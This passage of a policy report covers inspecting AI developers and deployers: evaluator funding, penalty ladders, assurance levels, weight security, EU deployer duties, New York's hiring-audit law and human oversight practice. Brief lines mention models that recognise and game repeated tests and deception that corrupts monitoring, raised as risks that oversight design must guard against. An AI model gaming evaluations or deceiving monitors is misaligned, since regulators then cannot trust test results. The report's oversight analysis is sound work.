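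Instead, developers could pay a levy into a central fund, and the regulator could assign the evaluators. A body like FINRA, which American brokers fund and the SEC supervises, could manage the fund. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that the head of Google DeepMind has proposed such a body for AI and that the White House is reviewing a similar plan. Industry funding is less worrying if a company can't withhold its share or pick a different inspector.

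Assigning evaluators to developers by lottery would work less well than it did in Gujarat. If four evaluators serve eight developers, each evaluator will soon meet the same companies again. But a lottery would still prevent a company from replacing a strict evaluator with a lenient one.

Back-checks may work better for AI developers than for polluting plants, because pollution changes from day to day and a secure log does not. If a second team repeats a random fifth of the resident inspectors' checks on the same log and gets a different answer, somebody has made a mistake or misreported. The second team should work outside the company's offices and report to a different manager. When it repeats a test of the model, it should use a different method, because a model that recognised the first test may recognise it again.

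### A ladder of penalties with refusal on it

The regulator should publish its penalties in advance. One possible ladder for a company that left its internal agents unmonitored is:

| Step | When the regulator uses it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Written finding | First lapse, no serious risk | The company has 14 days to fix it, and inspectors check the logs |
| Publication and more visits | The lapse continues or recurs within a year | The regulator publishes the finding and triples the rate of random visits |
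| Fine | The company ignores the finding, or **refuses or obstructs access** | A share of worldwide turnover, plus a daily penalty until it complies |
| Restriction | A serious risk remains | The company may not use the model for the risky work, even internally |
| Withdrawal | Nothing else has worked | The company must take the model off the market |

The steps and deadlines are illustrative. Restriction is the most important step for a regulator that would hesitate to shut down a widely used product, because it limits the dangerous activity without affecting customers. Many regulators would need new law to restrict internal use. If a lapse poses an immediate danger, the regulator should go straight to restriction.

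A company that refuses access faces a fine from the start, because it could otherwise gain by hiding evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors also count it against a company when it withholds access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. For example, if a company won't show the log of a safety test, the inspector records that there is no evidence the test took place.

If a violation carries a fine of 3% of turnover, a company that cuts the chance of proof from 60% to 20% by refusing to cooperate or giving a misleading reply saves 1.2% of turnover on average. But if refusal itself brings a 3% fine, cooperating is cheaper, whatever the company has done. Courts may not allow a fine for the hidden violation based only on an adverse inference from the refusal, which is another reason to make refusal an offence in itself.

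Better detection also lets regulators use smaller discounts to encourage companies to report their own violations. If inspectors have a 30% chance of finding a violation, the regulator has to cut the fine by more than 70% for companies that come forward. If the chance is 91%, a 10% discount is enough.

### Levels of assurance

Auditors who spend three weeks with a chatbot shouldn't express as much confidence as auditors who spend three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. They describe their cost estimates as rough.

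| Level | Length | What auditors get | Rough cost | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outside access to several versions, and the company's own statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, staff interviews, versions without safeguards | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs |
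| 3, high | Several years | All models and records, and the right to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Elaborate deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, checks on hardware, unannounced visits | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

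At Level 1, auditors can't answer an inspector's main question, because they largely take the company's word for what happens on ordinary days. The Google proposal that CFR describes, in which companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, is probably closest to this level. Level 2 is the first level at which auditors can find differences between written and actual practice, though only in the areas they sample.

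The proposal reserves unannounced inspections for level 4, along with technology that is not yet usable. Evidence from kitchen inspections suggests starting them earlier. Inspectors need no new hardware to check without warning whether a monitor is running, and a company that would never forge a log may still put things in order before a scheduled inspection. Random visits could therefore start at level 2, together with private interviews and secure logs.

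The cost looks modest for companies of this size. If a level 3 audit cost $5 million a year, eight of them would cost $40 million. Company staff time would be an additional cost.

Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. An inspector can establish with high assurance that a monitor ran all year without knowing whether it would catch a dangerous model. METR reported a similar difficulty at Anthropic, where much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

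Checking a developer's conduct is still worthwhile, because safeguards only work if they are switched on. But inspectors should state their confidence about conduct separately from their confidence about risk. Their report also needs an expiry date, because, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse automatically when the company makes a major change, such as a new model version.

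### Theft of weights and secrets

Anyone with access to a company's secrets can leak them, and an evaluator may be easier to hack than a developer. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and tried in May to reach its internal data through a connection left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

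Inspectors rarely need to remove anything valuable. They can work on the company's premises and equipment, run tests where the model weights are already stored, and leave with notes that a security officer has checked for technical secrets. A few inspectors barely increase the number of people with access to a large company's systems. An evaluator that holds secrets from all eight companies is a greater danger, so each team should see only one company's material. The European Commission must also assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing that expert.

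If inspectors work on company equipment, the company could see from its logs which files interest them. The Commission can order the company to switch off this logging during the Commission's evaluations. Alternatively, a third party could hold the logs and open them only if someone suspects theft.

Secrecy can also keep findings from the public. Inspectors could give the regulator the full report and publish a shorter one with a note of what is missing, like the note METR provided. The regulator should settle disagreements between the company and the inspectors about redactions, since the company may find it hard to distinguish trade secrets from information that is only embarrassing.

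### Too few qualified inspectors

Placing three resident inspectors at each of eight companies would take 24 people. A central team of 12 for searches and back-checks would bring the total to 36, as many as the AI Office's evaluation unit had in July. That is a small number for a government, but qualified people are scarce.

Many potential evaluators work for the developers. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude them, while loose rules would invite regulatory capture. The EU's medicines agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Uuk suggests that the AI Office admit people straight from AI companies until August 2028, then exclude anyone with a conflict of interest from the previous 12 months. In both periods, evaluators would have to wait 12 months before joining a developer, to discourage them from writing positive reports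 in the hope of a job.

The regulator could staff inspection teams mostly with experienced inspectors and investigators, plus a smaller number of technical specialists. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors are used to checking records against commitments, and former investigators know how to interview nervous staff.

### Computers in someone else's building

Many AI developers rent computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, according to the legal publication Lawfare. An inspector in a developer's office may therefore be thousands of miles from the machines that train its models.

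Inspectors can do most checks about as well remotely, because they can read settings and logs from anywhere. But the company controls the connection, just as a drug plant's staff control what a remote inspector sees when they hold the camera. An inspector should therefore sometimes choose a machine at random and have someone on site confirm what it is running.

An inspector can check a developer's computing use more easily when the developer rents its computers, because the cloud company keeps its own record of what it supplied and billed, much as payroll records show how many nurses worked in a nursing home. If the developer's logs show 90 units of computing and the invoice shows 120, the inspector can ask about the other 30. Developers that own their data centres, such as Google, have no such outside record, though electricity bills might give a rough check.

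### Developers beyond the regulator's reach

A national regulator can't send resident inspectors into a laboratory in a country that refuses them. Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation, says that Chinese laboratories will not voluntarily give the United States access. When these laboratories publish a model's weights, anybody can test the model, but the tests don't show whether the laboratory monitors its own agents or what it has yet to release.

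Control over market access gives regulators some leverage. Chinese audit firms opened their files to American inspectors after Congress threatened to ban trading in their clients' shares. A regulator could similarly require inspections of any developer that wants to sell in its country. The threat is weaker against a company that earns little there or releases its model weights for free, since users can copy them from almost anywhere.

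Inspecting AI developers in other countries would require governments to agree on inspections, as they did for nuclear material. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China on AI to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. Brundage and colleagues designed level 4 partly for such an agreement, in which neither side would rely on the other's word. Secure logs and compute accounting would be useful first steps, because regulators could test them on companies in their own countries before any treaty depended on them.

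## How to inspect organisations that use AI

A regulator can visit eight or so leading AI developers several times a year, but it can't visit deployers that often. Deployers are the organisations that use AI in their own work, including thousands of hospitals, employers, banks and public offices. If a regulator oversees 5,000 of them and can make 250 visits a year, it will visit each one about once every 20 years.

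Much of the harm also comes from how organisations use AI. Two companies may lease the same program for scoring job applications. One reads every application and treats the score as a rough guide, while the other rejects everyone who scores below 70 without reading their applications. Inspecting the developer would not reveal that cut-off. The Justice Department and other American agencies warned in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that developers do not always understand the settings in which others will use their systems.

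The deployer often can't tell how the system reaches its results. Burrows (2026), a former head of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. An inspector who asks why a candidate failed may learn only the score, but can still find out how the employer used it.

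### What EU law asks of deployers

The EU AI Act places duties on deployers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the full list, and a deployer could meet most of it on paper:

| Duty | What a deployer may show | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions | The manual | Whether staff use the system for the cases the manual describes |
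| Assign human oversight to competent, trained people with authority | An organisation chart | Whether the named person has ever overruled the system, and what happened next |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it if it may present a serious risk | A monitoring policy | How long staff took to act on the last warning |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them | A retention policy | Whether someone can retrieve a particular decision from last month |
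| Tell people when the system helps make decisions about them | A template letter | Whether last month's applicants received it |

The article *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes the same point about the organisation chart. It calls for a named reviewer, a trigger for stepping in and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

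These duties were due to apply to hiring tools and similar uses from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them and its other high-risk rules to December 2027 (August 2028 for AI in regulated products). Some transparency duties, including the rules on deepfakes, were not postponed, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

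Many systems will be exempt for longer. Under the European Parliament and Council's rules, the duties apply to a system already on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type of system, so an employer could buy a hiring tool in 2029 that was first sold in 2026 and have none of the duties in the table. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever the system's age. Inspectors will therefore need to see a tool's version history to know which rules apply.

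### New York's law on hiring software

New York City has more experience of regulating deployers. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and must publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool favours different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. American officials treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

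Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested how easily a job seeker could find these documents. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the results and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
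| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both. These figures can't show that about 95% broke the law, because an employer may not use such software, may send its notices by email, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders don't know who uses the tools and so can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law.

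The definition makes the problem worse because a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how their recruiters use it. An inspector could find out which duties apply by watching the recruiters work, which a student searching online can't do.

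Employers also had a financial reason not to publish their audits. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year, but a published audit with a poor ratio could lead to a much costlier discrimination lawsuit.

### What the published audits leave out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers every published audit the team could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a published audit.

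Some of the audits revealed very little. At least one auditor scored invented applicants with a random number generator. The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that covers none of its own decisions.

Pooling results across jobs can hide discrimination even when every figure is correct. Suppose a tool advances 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. If half of each group applies for each kind of job, the pooled rate is 45% for both groups and the impact ratio is 1, although the ratio within each kind of job is 0.5. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

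Missing data create another gap, because in 83% of the audits some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose another 100 applicants in the earlier example left out their sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, it advanced only 40 of 200 women, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test might lie below 0.8 in this worst case. If the missing applicants had the same make-up as the others, 28% of them lay below 0.8.

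The law also does not settle what the auditor should examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an audit may cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. An audit of the tool alone would miss a company's decision to reject every applicant who scores below 70.

### What the city's checks missed

New York City relied on complaints to enforce its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years and called the enforcement "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases in the same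 32 audits.

If all 17 potential violations were real and included the one the city had found, the department detected about 6% of them (1 ÷ 17). It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Reviewing published audits more carefully would help only partly, because it can't catch an employer that publishes none.

Complaints did not fill the gap. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline to report problems with hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports 12 test calls, and two real complaints in two years. Even a perfect helpline would probably have received few complaints, because a rejected applicant would have to know that software was involved, suspect that it was unfair, and know that a law covered it.

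The department has promised to route complaints properly and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. It also has more money and staff, a new research division and the power to issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's briefing. The demonstrations are a good idea, but one prepared by the employer resembles an announced inspection, so inspectors should choose the vacancy and the applications themselves.

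### How people oversee AI in practice

Lawmakers often count on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that staff who must approve each decision start rubber-stamping when they have too many to approve. It cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk score's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits, and another in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

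People do not always follow the software's advice, though. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk score 70% of the time, and other studies in which they often overruled one. Overruling the software does not always improve decisions. In one sentencing study, a defendant's race, age and marital status helped predict when judges departed from the advice. In another study, only some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm.

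Human monitors may also fail to pay attention when it matters most. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, cites an experiment in which monitors were less likely to step in when the recommendation was least accurate. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that one reason people miss errors is that organisations use AI only for tasks it does very well, so mistakes are rare and hard to spot.

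Most of this research comes from courts and laboratories. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies mostly use artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to observe how people oversee AI in their own jobs. An inspector therefore can't assume that a hospital's reviewers will do as well, or as badly, as volunteers in an experiment.

Agreement rates alone are a poor guide to how carefully people check an AI system's recommendations. Suppose a system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. A careful reviewer who catches 15 of them, and changes nothing else, agrees with the system 98.5% of the time, while one who approves everything unread agrees 100% of the time. These rates are almost identical, but inspectors could tell the reviewers apart by giving each of them 20 recommendations known to be wrong. The careful reviewer would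 catch about 15 and the other none.

### Finding out who uses what

An inspectorate can't choose whom to visit until it knows who uses AI. New York's null compliance is largely due to its lack of a register of these users. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send their audits to a central public archive, which would also stop them from overwriting last year's results, as some have done.

A useful register would list each system's purpose, vendor and version, the person who oversees it and roughly how many people it affects each year. The EU requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems, but Article 26 of the AI Act does not require private deployers to do so, so a wider register would need new law.

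Organisations also leave AI tools off the register. A state audit found that New York City relies on its agencies to declare their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). A separate audit of state agencies found that some were unsure whether their tools counted as AI, and that the motor vehicles department had exempted its facial recognition from review (BABL AI, *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*). The regulator can check the register against vendors' customer lists.

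The regulator can also estimate how many users of high-risk systems are missing from the register by contacting organisations that registered nothing. If 10% of these organisations use a high-risk system and the regulator checks 100 of them at random, it should find about ten users and will almost certainly find at least one. Most of these checks need only a phone call and a request to see the software.

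The regulator can then use the register to score each system's risk, based on how many people it affects, how badly a mistake could hurt them and whether anyone has complained. Of 250 visits, the regulator might choose 200 by score and 50 at random, because random visits reveal when the score has stopped working. When inspectors find a fault in a vendor's product, they should tell the vendor's other customers, which may help hundreds of organisations at once.

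### Applying as an ordinary customer

The Comptroller's staff learned more about the city's helpline by calling it a few times than they could have from its written procedures. Inspectors can test organisations that use AI in the same way, by applying for a job or a loan or asking a chatbot for advice. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English.

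The best test for discrimination is to submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail, such as the name. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented CVs to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago. CVs with white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

If inspectors test a hiring system by sending unmatched applications and see only who advances, they need nearly 400 from each group to distinguish reliably between pass rates of 50% and 40%. They need fewer if they send matched pairs. They also learn much more from each pair if they later look up both scores in the logs, because two CVs that differ only in the name should score the same.

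Inspectors can test an AI system by submitting invented applications for jobs or benefits. Invented job applications waste recruiters' time, and a false claim for benefits may be a crime, so the law should authorise these tests, and inspectors should withdraw each application once they have the result. Inspectors should not plant fake patients in a busy emergency department. They can instead run past cases through a copy of the hospital's system, after adding errors to some of them.

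### Logs, and the people who make them

Suppose a benefits office's procedure requires an officer to read the whole file, which takes five minutes, before accepting a recommendation to refuse a claim. The log shows that one officer accepted 400 recommendations in a seven-hour day, or one every 63 seconds. An inspector needs no knowledge of AI to see that the officer did not follow the procedure.

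Logs can also show whether only junior staff ever overrule the system, or whether overrides stopped after a manager set a speed target. The survey of data governance suggests safeguards that leave records inspectors can check. Reviewers can write down their own judgement before they see the recommendation, and give a reason whether they agree or disagree. If 300 reasons in a row read "agree with assessment", the safeguard isn't working.

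The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for organisations that inspectors seldom visit. A company that recruits graduates every October could delete that month's logs in April, and an inspector who came in June would not find them. Article 26 requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a regulator could reasonably insist that logs be kept for a full recruitment cycle. Inspectors also need a right to get logs from vendors that hold them, but New York's law puts its duties only on employers.

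Inspectors should also sit beside staff, ideally without notice, and ask them to handle the next ten real cases and explain each decision. They may find that overruling the system takes six screens and a supervisor's approval, while agreeing takes one click. Staff will take more care than usual with an inspector in the room, so inspectors should compare what they see with the logs. If a reviewer spends six minutes on each case during the visit but spent 40 seconds the week before, the inspector probably hasn't seen how that reviewer normally works.

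### Using inspectors who already visit

Few regulators could hire enough AI specialists to visit thousands of deployers, but inspectors already visit many of them for other reasons. Officials who check a nursing home's care could ask how its software sets staffing levels, and bank examiners could use loan files to trace how credit scores affected decisions. EU law already treats banks that comply with financial rules on internal governance as meeting their duty to monitor AI systems.

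If an existing inspectorate makes 2,000 visits a year and adds two hours on AI to each, it needs 4,000 more hours, or about two and a half full-time staff. Without extra money, inspectors would have less time to check hygiene or medicines, which may matter more to patients.

General inspectors will miss technical faults, so they need specialists to call. New York shows that having experts in another office is not enough. The inspectorate should list the findings that require a referral, such as a log that nobody can retrieve or different scores for two matched applications. In the EU, bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority for a deployer's documents, so an equality body could examine a hiring tool without its own technical team.

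### Small organisations and the first visit

A dental practice that uses AI to read X-rays can't employ a compliance officer, so heavy duties may push small organisations like it away from AI. Some New York employers stopped using AI hiring tools even though nobody was enforcing the city's law on them, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether that hurt applicants depends on whether the recruiters who replaced the software were fairer.

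EU law makes some allowances. Smaller companies face the lower of the two maximum fines, while large ones face the higher, and national authorities can issue warnings. The Commission must also write guidance on deployers' duties, with particular attention to small firms and local public authorities. The dental practice could put most of what an inspector needs on a single page: who checks the AI's readings, when that person should overrule them, whom to call if the system goes wrong, and where the logs are.

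Giving advice instead of a penalty on a first visit makes sense for a practice that never wrote this page. But if a first visit can never bring a penalty and visits come on average once in 20 years, a deployer that cares only about money has little reason to comply before the first one. The regulator should limit leniency to honest mistakes that hurt nobody, allow 30 days to correct them, and check the corrections by email or video. It should not be lenient with an organisation that hid a system from the register, deleted logs or invented records of human review. Publishing the most common mistakes, without naming the small firms that made them, would let deployers that were not inspected that year correct their own.
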